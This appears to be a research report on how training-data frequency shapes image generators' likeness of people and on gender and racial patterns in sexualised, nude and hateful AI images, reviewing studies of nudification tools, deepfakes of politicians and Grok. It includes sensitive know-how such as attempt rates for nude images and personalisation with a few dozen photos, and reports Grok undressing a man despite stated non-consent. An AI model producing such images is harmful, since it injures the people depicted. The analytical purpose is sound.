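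The thresholds agree fairly well with human judgement. Fifteen participants rated how closely generated pictures resembled 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold and half below. The ratings agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%), compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

To treat these numbers as the result of the ideal experiment, one has to accept three assumptions:

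1. People within a set are interchangeable, so that someone with 300 images shows what would happen to anyone else with 300.
2. Nothing else that affects likeness varies along with the image count.
3. Every image of a person contributes equally to what the model learns.

Verma and colleagues tested interchangeability by comparing people whose image counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in their similarity scores was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians, on a scale where the best-known faces reached about 0.5. These averages are weaker evidence of interchangeability than they appear, because the team evidently averaged signed differences (both averages for art styles were negative). Positive and negative differences can cancel out, so the average can be near zero even if individual people's scores differ widely.

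Interchangeability is also the assumption that most needs testing for this report's question. If a model needed 200 images to learn a White man's face and 600 to learn a Black woman's, pooling everyone would give one number somewhere in between. The measuring tools can distort such a test. In early experiments, Verma and colleagues used a face recognition program that had trouble telling people in some demographic groups apart, so similarity scores differed drastically between groups. They replaced it with one that worked well across groups.

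The assumption that people's pictures differ only in number is also doubtful. Famous people may have more professional portraits as well as more pictures, and a model probably learns more from a sharp portrait than from a blurred snapshot.

Image counts did not always predict how well the model drew someone. The count for one actor was only 172 images, well below the threshold, but the model drew her far better than people with similar counts. Her first name has two spellings, and the other spelling matched another 12,177 images. Aliases like this explained most of the cases in which the model drew someone unexpectedly well. The model drew some other people badly even though they had plenty of images. Verma and colleagues found no common cause, but several of these people appeared mostly in group photographs. One woman was alone in only six of her 706 pictures. If a caption names one person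 and the picture shows five, the model has little information about which face belongs to the name. The team acknowledges that this contradicts the assumption that all images count equally.

### From faces to everything else

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at how frequency affects performance more generally. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, animals, scenes and activities, and counted how often each appeared in both the caption and the picture across five training sets. They then tested ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

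performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in images produces the same improvement. Going from 100 to 1,000 images helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step requires a hundred times as many new images.

The relationship held for CLIP after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also held in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures. The evidence for generators is weaker because it relies largely on automatic scores for how attractive a picture is and how well it fits the prompt, and the trend was inconsistent in an existing set of human ratings. The team therefore ran a small study in which six volunteers compared Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures with real photographs. The portraits again improved with the logarithm of the number of captions that named the person.

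The same kind of data can appear to show a steady rise or a threshold, depending partly on the method used. An algorithm that looks for shifts in an average will find one even in a smooth rise. Udandarao and colleagues averaged their results over ranges of frequency, which would blur a sudden jump. Verma and colleagues did see a marked rise in likeness, so likeness may well increase steeply somewhere in the hundreds of images. But 364 is an estimate of where good likenesses become common, and a person with fewer images is not necessarily safe.

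Frequency could also correlate with performance for another reason. For example, common things may be easier to draw. Experiments that change the frequency help to rule this out. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that shows CLIP-type models rare concepts more often. On LAION-400M, the resulting model recognised rare concepts better than a standard model trained on twice as many samples, and it lost almost no performance on common ones.

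An experiment with an image generator suggests that the balance of training data can matter as well as the quantity. For *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), researchers trained a model on pictures of pianos and pictures of submarines, with none showing both, and then asked it for both in one picture. With 3,000 images of one object and 30 of the other, the model succeeded 16% of the time. Five times as many images of each raised this only to 20%. With 150 of each, it succeeded 56% of the time, despite having far fewer images in total. A second pair of concepts gave a similar result. These percentages come from only 25 test captions per pair, and results for pianos and submarines may not carry over to people. Still, a group's share of the data may affect how easily a model can place its members in an unfamiliar scene, even when the absolute number of pictures is adequate.

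### Newer models

The training data of models more recent than Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which date from 2022, are not fully public, so researchers have to use substitutes for image counts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used how often each concept appeared in a collection of natural images. In all four generators it covers, concepts rare in that collection tended to show larger mismatches between real and generated pictures.

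In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used fame, measured by visits to a person's Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for how many pictures of that person a model trained on. They generated pictures for 1,269 names with two versions each of SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, and Flux, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs. All four models produced more recognisable likenesses of more famous people. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.53, so fame accounts for roughly 13–28% of the variation in likeness. Page visits are only a rough guide to the number of training pictures, so the true link between that number and likeness may be stronger.

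Flux reproduced faces less well than SDXL. For one actor, the similarity scores were above 0.37 with both versions of SDXL and below 0.07 with both versions of Flux. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that Flux's developers removed names from the captions or replaced the captions with machine-written descriptions. If so, a developer can greatly raise the imitation threshold without removing any photographs, because a model cannot connect a name with a face if the two never appear together.

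When a model did not recognise a name, it generated an invented face whose sex, race and age reflected what the name suggested. Demographic associations in the data therefore affect the picture even when the model has learned nothing about the individual, but the picture is not a likeness of that person.

Alper and colleagues leave open whether models memorise some groups' faces better than others'. This is hard to settle because the software that scores likeness agrees with people less closely for some groups than for others. The researchers asked people to rate the likeness of SDXL's pictures of 100 celebrities and compared the ratings with the software's scores. The correlation was 0.74 for White faces but 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian faces, and 0.65 for men but 0.47 for women. If the software gave a model low scores for Asian women, no one could be sure whether the model had drawn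 them poorly or the software had misjudged the likeness.

### Two people in one data set

Suppose a data set contains 50 pictures of a music teacher and 5,000 of a television presenter, all captioned with their names. Someone types a name into a model trained on this data, without adding any photographs.

The presenter is far above every threshold that Verma and colleagues found for faces, and the teacher is far below all of them. The model should therefore draw a recognisable presenter but, for the teacher, an invented person whose apparent age, sex and race fit the name. The logarithmic rule gives a similar answer. It places the two people two tenfold steps apart, so another 450 pictures of the teacher would close half of the gap. Another 450 pictures of the presenter would improve the presenter's likeness by only about 2% of the gap, because log₁₀(5,450 ÷ 5,000) is about 0.04 and the gap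 is 2.

The prediction could be wrong for either person. If the presenter nearly always appears with a panel of guests, far fewer than 5,000 pictures may be useful. At the rate of six solo pictures in 706, there would be 42. If the teacher has the same name as a well-known footballer, the model will probably draw the footballer. If the developer removed names from the captions, the model might fail to draw either person.

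This prediction doesn't depend on either person's sex or race. Demographic makeup matters here only if people in some groups are more likely to have hundreds of captioned pictures, or if a model needs more pictures to learn some groups' faces. No published audit has counted how many people in each group have that many pictures, and existing face recognition software is an unreliable tool for measuring whether some groups' faces take more pictures to learn.

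The threshold also applies only to prompts without photographs. An abuser who has pictures of the teacher can use them to personalise an open-weight model, and a few dozen are often enough, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). So a low count protects the teacher from someone who knows only their name, but does little to stop a pupil who can copy photographs from the school's website.

### Large groups and rare combinations

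Whole demographic groups appear in far more images, and the logarithmic rule then predicts small differences between them. Men make up 42% of the people in LAION-400M and women 35%, a ratio of 1.2. Since log₁₀(1.2) is about 0.08, the expected advantage in drawing men is about 8% of the gain from a tenfold increase in images. White people outnumber Black people by about four to one, so the expected advantage in drawing white people is about 60% of that gain. These figures are extrapolations, because Udandarao and colleagues did not test demographic groups and their curves sometimes dipped slightly for the most common concepts. But they suggest that the overall imbalance between men and women in the data has little effect on how well a model can draw either.

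A model's ability is likely to differ more between groups in settings where one group seldom appears. If a word occurs in 1,000 captions and a group makes up 2% of the people in those pictures, the model has 20 examples of that group in that setting. A group with a 50% share would have 500, or 25 times as many. However, the model may also be able to compose the picture from things it learned separately, and the better it can do this, the less the lack of direct examples limits it.

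## How image generators differ in what they produce of women, men and racial groups

A shortage of training examples can stop a model from putting a piano and a submarine in the same picture. It may also prevent some kinds of harmful pictures of people but not others. To make a fake nude that passes as real, an abuser needs a model that draws bodies convincingly, which should be easiest for groups with many nude pictures in the training data. A racist caricature doesn't have to look real, so a model that draws a group's members badly may still produce demeaning images of them if most of the group's few training pictures show crime or sex.

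### Ten Stable Diffusion models in 2024

Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, compared the harmful images that Stable Diffusion models make of men, women and racial groups. In June 2024 they selected the five most downloaded versions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the five most downloaded on a site popular with hobbyists. Members of the hobbyist site had fine-tuned the second five.

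The team wrote 50 prompts. Ten asked for nude men, ten for nude women, ten for sexual acts and ten for violence. These 40 general prompts did not mention anyone's race or age. The other ten placed public figures in embarrassing or compromising scenes, and the team repeated them for each figure. Every model made 20 pictures for each prompt, which gave 8,000 general pictures and 16,000 of public figures. The team used a commercial moderation program to check the pictures for nudity and violence, and other programs to check whether celebrities were recognisable and to classify people's apparent race.

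No model refused a request. On average, 35.5% of a model's pictures passed as safe. The figure was lowest for one of the hobbyists' models, at 18.38%, and highest for Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten, at 55.13%. The nude and sexual pictures differed by sex and race:

| | Nude men | Nude women | Sexual acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genitals cropped out or hidden | 54.15% | 18.4% | not reported |
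| Genitals of the other sex | about 12% | 0% | not reported |
| People classified as White | 50.6% | 38.1% | 34.6% |
| People classified as Black | 5.07% | 7.03% | 11.68% |

Some of the men had female genitals, an error DeepNude also made. Others had a mixture of male and female anatomy, which the researchers describe but do not count. The researchers also judged by eye that the models drew nude women more precisely than nude men.

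These figures give a rough estimate of how many attempts a user would need, which averages 1/p if a share p of the pictures succeeds. About 82% of the pictures of nude women showed genitals, so a user would need 1.2 attempts. Only 46% of the pictures of nude men showed genitals, and some of those were female. If the 12% refers to all pictures of nude men, then 34% had the right anatomy and a user would need about three attempts. If it refers only to pictures that showed genitals, a user would need about 2.5. Counting the mixtures as failures would raise both estimates for men.

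The models were worse at drawing nude men, but a difference of one or two attempts would hardly deter someone who can generate pictures at home for almost nothing. The results are also averages over ten models, and an abuser can pick whichever works best.

Black people made up about a quarter of the people in pictures of gang violence (Schneider and Hagendorff give both 24.5% and 25.45%), compared with 12.36% across all the pictures and 7.93% in nude and sexual ones. That is twice their overall share but not a majority, although the paper says these prompts "predominantly" produced Black people. Its appendix lists only two prompts for collective violence, so the result may depend heavily on their wording. Stable Diffusion 3 did not fit the pattern, as 48% of the people in its pictures of gang violence were White and 0.42% were Black.

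The models rarely produced recognisable public figures in the compromising scenes. They produced sensitive pictures of them smoking or gambling about 8% of the time in each case, and hardly ever in the other scenes. The rates were this low even though Verma and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion could reproduce the faces of people who appeared in a few hundred training images. A likely reason is that the models had to combine a particular face with an unusual scene. Schneider and Hagendorff expect the risk to grow as models get better at combining concepts.

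### What the pictures reveal about the training data

Schneider and Hagendorff write that the racial patterns "can very likely be traced back to biases inherent in the training data". They also infer from the anatomical errors that the data contained more female nudity than male. But they did not examine any training data, so both conclusions are based only on the generated pictures.

The anatomical errors are the best evidence for a link to the training data. A model that drew female genitals when the prompt asked for a man failed to follow the prompt, and the most natural explanation is a lack of training examples. The cropping is weaker evidence because it may only be a default. If most people who post photographs of nude men crop them at the waist, a model will do the same, but it might still draw the rest of the body when a prompt asks for it.

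Even if training data caused the errors, the cause may not be the web data that auditors have studied. Five of the ten models were community fine-tunes, whose makers chose the additional training pictures, and Schneider and Hagendorff say the pattern was especially clear in two of these. Like DeepNude's maker, the fine-tuners may have had little use for pictures of nude men. The shortage of male examples would then be a result of what users wanted.

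Another weakness of the racial results is that the team assigned race with DeepFace, which had counted many more men in LAION-5B's re-release than FairFace did. If DeepFace tends to label faces in dark or blurred street scenes as Black, it would exaggerate the racial difference between violent and nude pictures.

The models' output can still be compared roughly with the audit of LAION-400M. Among the people whom the audit's classifier assigned to a race, more than half were White and about 14% were Black. The White share of nude and sexual pictures, 41.1%, is therefore no higher than one would expect from the data, while the Black share is about half the expected level. In the audit, crime-related words in the captions raised the Black share by 51%, which would take 14% to about 21%, fairly close to the Black share of the violent pictures the models produced.

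This agreement could be partly coincidence. The same audit found a much larger increase for Middle Eastern people, whom Schneider and Hagendorff don't mention in connection with violence. Stable Diffusion 3 is an exception, possibly because its developers changed the pictures, the captions or the later tuning, but the study could not distinguish between these.

### Preference scores as a rival explanation

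Reward models, as well as training pictures, influence what a generator draws. These programs score pictures, often after learning from people's choices between generated images. Developers use the scores to select training pictures, fine-tune generators and pick the best of several outputs.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether these scores affect how people appear. They took three fast generators, left the weights unchanged and searched for the starting noise that would earn the highest score:

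s* = arg max R(G(s, p), p)

Here s is the starting noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the reward model. In the part of the study on sexual content, the prompts stated each person's race and sex and described everyday activities, such as holding a phone.

One of the reward models, PickScore, was trained on the choices of people using an image-generation website. Searching for a high PickScore increased how often a detector classed pictures as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The search sometimes undressed people who had been clothed in the first picture.

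Searching with reward models also changed people's apparent race. The prompts in this test didn't mention race, and the searches began from noise that produced people of a particular race and sex. Searching with the reward model HPS turned 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people, and searching with another, ImageReward, turned 76.1%. Pictures that began with White people overwhelmingly still showed White people afterward.

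The generator and its training data were the same before and after each search, so the reward model must have caused the shift. Skewed output is therefore weaker evidence of skewed training images. But the search can only find pictures the generator could already make, so its training data still limit the results. The reward models also learned from data, but their data recorded people's tastes as well as what the pictures showed.

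*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) supports the idea that taste plays a part. Five reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, regardless of the caption. Two scoring programs not trained on such preferences behaved differently. The paper acknowledges that imbalanced training data could make some edits to a face look better than others, which might account for part of the difference in scores.

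Schneider and Hagendorff do not report whether the makers of their ten models used preference scores. Some of these scores strongly favour White faces, so their use could help explain why so many of the nude people were White. Preference scores are a poor explanation of the anatomical errors, because even people who prefer pictures of attractive women are unlikely to prefer pictures of men with female genitals.

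### Sexual images that nobody asked for

Models sometimes sexualise people by default, when the prompt gives no reason to. This can harm the groups concerned, and it shows which associations a model has learned.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, came across the problem by accident while studying how Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts people from 27 countries. They asked for ordinary front-facing photographs, but for women from some countries, the safety filter replaced around seven to ten of every 50 pictures with black squares. They then ran the remaining pictures through a nudity detector, which has a "sexy" category for images that are sexually suggestive but not pornographic.

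| Country named in the prompt | Average "sexy" score for women |
|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 0.73 |
| Peru | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.62 |
| India | 0.39 |
| United States | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.28 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.13 |

The average for men was 0.04. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while pictures of women from Latin America, India and Egypt tended to emphasise their breasts and hips.

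The scores are best read as a rough ranking. The paper describes them as probabilities, but for several countries the averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to more than 1. The paper also calls Egyptian women highly sexualised, although they scored below American women. The high scores for Latin American women are much clearer, and would probably have been even higher if the filter had not removed 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru.

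Ethiopian and Japanese women had the lowest scores in the table, so the pattern does not hold for all non-Western women. The order also does not follow directly from LAION's captions. Birhane and colleagues had found sexual terms more often with "Desi" than with "Latina", yet the score for Venezuelan women was twice that for Indian women. But the prompts named countries, and captions that say "India" may accompany very different pictures from captions that say "Desi". A model could therefore sexualise a group under one name and not under another.

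Ghosh and Caliskan think the training data are at least partly responsible but "cannot attribute this to the dataset alone". They point to the people who rated LAION images. Those ratings matter because Stable Diffusion was trained further on pictures selected by LAION's aesthetic score. Abdel Magid and colleagues later found that optimising for this score on one generator also raised sexual content more for women than for men.

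Words for gender identities can have a similar effect. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) inserted such words into neutral and commercial captions and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL·E 2 and the smaller DALL·E mini. Six people examined 984 of the pictures and found real or implied nudity in 12% of those made with words for trans people, and in 14% of those made with "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use for a gender identity. Both rates were significantly higher than for captions that simply used "man", "woman" or "person".

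Prompts with the word "cisgender" also led to nudity in 8% of cases. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the letters "gender" may have triggered it. Some of the effect may therefore come from the kinds of pages where such words appear, rather than from how often trans people appear nude in the data. That would fit Díaz and colleagues' finding that words for queer identities often appear beside sexual topics in LAION-400M. DALL·E 2 also blocked some harmless prompts that mentioned trans people, and a filter of this kind can make a group harder to depict at all.

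More recent evidence is mixed. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated how sexual they found pictures generated from positive, negative and neutral descriptions. They rated the pictures of women from neutral prompts as less sexual than those of men from positive or negative prompts, and negative wording raised the ratings for both sexes. Sexualised defaults are evidently not fixed in every image generator, and they can depend on words unrelated to sex or race.

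### Hateful images on request

People who want to make hateful images usually word their prompts to get specific content. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) measured how much this wording matters in four early models, counting images as unsafe if they were sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Across all the prompts, 14.56% of the images were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate (18.92%) and DALL·E 2 the lowest (7.16%), according to first author Qu's summary, *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023).

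With captions of ordinary objects, 0.5% of the images were unsafe. With harmful prompts, the rate was between 15.83% and 50.56%, depending on the model. Harmful wording therefore raised the rate at least thirtyfold, while the overall rates of the best and worst models differed less than threefold.

The team also tested whether Stable Diffusion could combine a known hateful symbol with a chosen person or community. With personalisation, 24% of the attempts produced a usable hateful meme that showed features of both. Personalisation can supply the symbol and the prompt can name the target, so a user doesn't have to rely on the model's existing associations. Neither the abstract nor Qu's summary gives success rates by community, so they don't show whether some communities are easier to attack.

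*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures by target group for much newer models. It studies pictures in which animals or a popular toy character stand in for people. Racist propaganda has long used this device, and the paper cites recent AI-made examples on TikTok that mock Black people as monkeys and gorillas. One had 3.9 million views before it was removed. Such images can reach a large audience, but view counts do not show which model made an image or what data it was trained on.

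The researchers collected hateful scenes about Asian, Black, Jewish and Muslim people and asked current models to recreate them with the substitute characters. Some tests used only text, and others began with an existing picture. The models returned an image for 92.1% of 14,250 requests, and human reviewers judged 95.9% of those images hateful. In the text-only tests, the results for the four groups were very similar:

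| Group targeted | Requests that produced an image | Images judged hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Black people | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| Jewish people | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Muslim people | 95.9% | 100% |

The number of source scenes ranged from four about Jewish people to 16 about Black people, so the small differences between groups mean little. The reviewers had also seen the human version of each scene, which may have helped them spot a hateful meaning that other viewers would miss.

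Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that how a group is represented in the training data limits hateful imagery of it. Training sets are unlikely to contain many pictures of cats or toys acting out these scenes. The models evidently composed them from things they had learned separately, and did so for every group. Associations in the data probably matter more when a prompt is vague, such as a request for pictures of a gang, than when the user describes the whole scene and so supplies the stereotype.

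Differences between developers were larger than differences between groups. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned an image for 66.6% of the text-only requests, while each of the other seven models did so for at least 96%. Chu and colleagues do not attribute all the missing images to safety measures. But every image GPT Image 2 returned in this test was hateful, so the model could draw the scenes. Its lower rate is therefore weak evidence about its training data.

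### Do newer models still draw women better?

Most of the models that Schneider and Hagendorff tested date from 2022 or 2023, or build on models from those years. Two tests from 2026 cover a more common form of abuse, nudifying an uploaded photograph. The photograph supplies the face, so only the model's ability to draw the body could favour one sex.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether invisible changes to a photograph can prevent this. To avoid using real people, the researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults, split evenly between women and men and among 27 nationalities. Only one of the four protection methods worked well, and only if the defender knew in advance exactly which part of the picture the attacker would alter.

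The balanced design would suit a comparison between the sexes, but the published results are averages over everyone. They do allow a minimum for men. The team scored each altered picture as

S = N + E

where N is 1 if a detector finds nudity and 0 if it does not, and E is the exposed share of the body, which cannot exceed 1. For unprotected pictures, the average was 1.78 in the setting where the alterations worked best. N must therefore have averaged at least 0.78, which means that the detector found nudity in at least 78% of the pictures. Half of them showed men. Even if it found nudity in every picture of a woman, it must have done so in at least 56% of the pictures of men.

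This rules out a model that can undress only women, but the quality of the images could still differ greatly between women and men. The score counts any nudity that the detector recognises, so a man's bare chest may have been enough. It also does not check whether the anatomy is right. The study's measure of realism would be a poor way to compare the sexes because it uses PickScore, which favours sexualised images. The undressing model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, so the results cannot show whether the difference persists in current models.

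For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing tools on Hugging Face in June 2026. Seven of them undressed the person in a test picture in response to a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

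According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the test picture showed an AI-generated woman. The investigators did not report a matching test with a man, or any results by ethnicity. They also asked for only partial nudity, which would be a poor test of the errors Schneider and Hagendorff found, because those mostly concerned genitals. The study shows that many easily available models can undress a woman, but not whether they are worse at undressing a man.

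It is therefore unclear whether the difference in quality has lasted. Newer models may have narrowed it by getting better at combining familiar things, but that skill is of limited help if a model has seen few examples of a body part. Anyone who wanted to add the missing examples could do so by fine-tuning the model. A model's refusal to undress a man would not show that it lacks the ability, since the refusal could come from a safety rule.

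Much of the material for a proper comparison already exists. Qiwei and colleagues have published their balanced set of synthetic adults. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul's follow-up to the Hugging Face investigation, describes a system that automatically finds tools capable of undressing people. Researchers could run such a system on matched pictures of women and men and have people check the results for correct anatomy. The number of attempts would matter as much as the quality of the best picture, because an abuser can discard the failures.

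## Who is targeted, and whether data or demand explains it

The harm premise is that differences in how well a model works on different groups determine who the victims are. Image generators have undressed women more reliably than men, but that would have little effect on who gets hurt if abusers had no interest in targeting men anyway. Several counts published since 2025 help test this premise, and the most useful come from tools that work on both sexes.

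### Personalised models of celebrities

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute studied personalised models on Hugging Face and CivitAI, a site for sharing image generators. By December 2024, CivitAI's users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

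The researchers also examined 2,083 personalised versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from both sites. Judging by the names, 96.4% depicted women and 3.6% depicted men. Models of women accounted for 98.4% of the downloads on CivitAI, so the average model of a woman was downloaded roughly twice as often as the average model of a man. Downloads are a better guide to what users want than the number of models, because a few enthusiasts make many of the models, including one person who had uploaded 975.

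Not all of these models are for pornography. CivitAI prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", though some makers probably avoided such words to stay within the rules. The site has since banned all models of real people.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examines what CivitAI's users generate, using data on more than 40 million images from the site. Wagner and Cetinic ran age and gender classification software on a sample of about 40,000. Women outnumbered men by 6.24 to 1 and made up 86% of the people whose gender the software could classify. In LAION-400M, men are the majority. CivitAI's users and model makers have therefore reversed the proportions in the web data that Stable Diffusion was trained on.

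Many of these pictures show invented or cartoon characters, so they are evidence of users' tastes but can't be used to count victims. About 85% of the images of women were rated above the site's all-ages level, as were 74% of the images of men. The main difference was how many pictures people made of each sex.

### People who are not famous

Celebrities are easy to count because their names appear in model titles, but most victims may not be famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 41 days in early 2026 on a 4chan board where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. The researchers found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos and 16,876 requests. People who were not celebrities were the subjects of 55.8% of the images and videos and 74.8% of the requests.

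The paper contrasts this with 4.7% in earlier research and concludes that abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. The choice of site probably explains some of the difference, since a leading marketplace in the earlier research accepted only celebrities as targets. The software that identified celebrities was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. But a large share of requests clearly concerned private individuals.

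Of the 864 sexual models of particular people that users shared on the board, 98.6% still depicted female celebrities.

As part of its investigation of Hugging Face, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing pages, which recorded visitors' requests and always returned an error message. In one week the pages received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people in these requests, which numbered about 650. Only 3.6% of the requests involved anyone recognisable, so the figure for women mostly concerns ordinary people.

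This is unusually direct evidence about demand, because the pages produced no images and so could not have worked better on women than on men. Visitors may still have learned from other tools that pictures of men turn out badly. AI Forensics also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

### Politicians

Politicians allow a fairer comparison because the men and women in a parliament hold the same office and usually have the same kind of official portrait online. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or voyeuristic pictures of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

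Shultz compared the sexes with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p_w ÷ (1 − p_w)] ÷ [p_m ÷ (1 − p_m)]

where p_w and p_m are the chances that a woman and a man appear in the results. When both chances are small, this is close to the simple ratio between them. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning, national law and the migration background that a name suggests, Shultz put the ratio at 33.

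The ratio is probably too high as a measure of deepfakes alone, because the list included sites devoted to candid pictures of women. Many of the results were also not deepfakes. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), sexual images of 38 politicians were online at the time. Many of the others appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Some of these pages rated the women's bodies. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records whose content Shultz could not find, so at most one of the 38 was a man.

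A second search, reported in *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), checked the European Parliament's 720 members against 200 sites in late September 2026 and found 46 women and four men. All eight members with a sexual image online were women. The gap was larger in the US Congress, where a search of 11 deepfake sites found that women were 70 times more likely than men to be targets (The Markup, *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024).

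A shortage of men's bodies in the training data might explain part of these gaps, if the tools behind the pages work badly on men. In an article for EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, Shultz writes that many nudification apps do not work on pictures of men at all. The gaps cannot be due to a shortage of men's faces, because Shultz notes that a single official portrait is enough to make a fake, and male politicians have portraits too.

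### Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, users of X could reply to someone's photograph and have Grok alter it, which gave the best chance to see what people do with a tool that works on both sexes. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1. Another AI model labelled them, and a manual check of 100 images agreed with its figures. People appeared in 94% of the images, and 74% of those images showed women. In 55% of the images with people, someone wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. Of the people in minimal clothing, 81% were women.

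These percentages make it possible to separate two causes of the gap. Take 1,000 images with people, and assume that each shows one person and that everyone who is not a woman is a man:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 740 | 260 |
| Images with minimal clothing | 446 | 104 |
| Share with minimal clothing | 60% | 40% |

Among the Grok images showing people in minimal clothing, women outnumbered men 4.3 to 1. This is because there were 2.8 times as many images of women as of men, and an image of a woman was 1.5 times as likely as an image of a man to show minimal clothing. Most of the gap therefore comes from whose pictures people asked Grok to make or alter.

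Larger counts confirm the scale but are less useful for comparing the sexes. In *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, The New York Times (2026) estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 41%, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% sexualised men, women or children. The two estimates used different methods and the newspaper's was deliberately cautious, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share that sexualised men and children.

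Grok could evidently undress men in photographs as well. In a Reuters test, carried by LexisNexis, a reporter uploaded a photograph of a male colleague, told Grok that the man would not consent, and still received sexualised pictures of him. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a similar test by a journalist at The Verge, who used pictures of himself. Grok readily undressed him, although xAI had by then restricted such images of women to some extent. These few trials by reporters don't show that the pictures of men were as convincing as those of women.

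### Three explanations

The number of victims in a group depends on how often people try to abuse its members and how often they succeed. For women (w) and men (m),

V_w ÷ V_m = (A_w ÷ A_m) × (s_w ÷ s_m)

where V is the number of successful fakes, A is the number of attempts and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The explanations for the gap differ in which ratio they hold responsible.

The data-supply explanation is that the web has more nude pictures of women than of men, so tools succeed more often with women, and abusers use the tools where they work. DeepNude's maker gave this reason for his app. If it is right, women's share of the victims should fall towards half when tools work equally well on both sexes.

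The demand explanation is that abusers mostly want sexual images of women. This demand also shapes the data and the tools, because websites publish what their visitors look for and developers build what customers will pay for. If this is right, making a tool work equally well on men would lead to some more male victims, but most victims would still be women.

Supply and demand could also reinforce each other. If tools work better on women, they attract people who want pictures of women, and those people make more models, guides and example images of women. If so, women's share of the victims should stay high after the tools get better at depicting men, then fall slowly as people build the same resources for images of men. Over a few weeks, this would look the same as the effect of demand alone.

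Data supply does not explain the size of the gap. The ten Stable Diffusion models that Schneider and Hagendorff tested showed correct genitals in about 82% of the pictures of nude women and at least 34% of those of nude men. With equal numbers of attempts, this would make women about 71% of the victims. The counts are all higher:

| Count | Women's share | Could poor results for men explain the gap? |
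|---|---|---|
| Personalised models in *Deepfakes on Demand* | 96% | Partly: a model can learn a man's face but may draw his body badly |
| People whom visitors to AI Forensics' pages tried to sexualise | 95% | Only if visitors expected poor results |
| National politicians in Shultz's search | 94% | Partly: some of the linked tools may fail on men |
| People in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample from Grok | 81% | Hardly: Grok produced such images of men |

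The Grok figure is the most important one because it comes closest to the case of equal ability. Women were still a large majority, as the demand explanation predicts. But men's share was about four times as high as among the requests to AI Forensics' pages, as we would expect if ability also mattered. The difference could have other causes. A picture in a bikini is milder than a nude, X is a public place, and many of the pictures of men may have been jokes. Grok's output surged after xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

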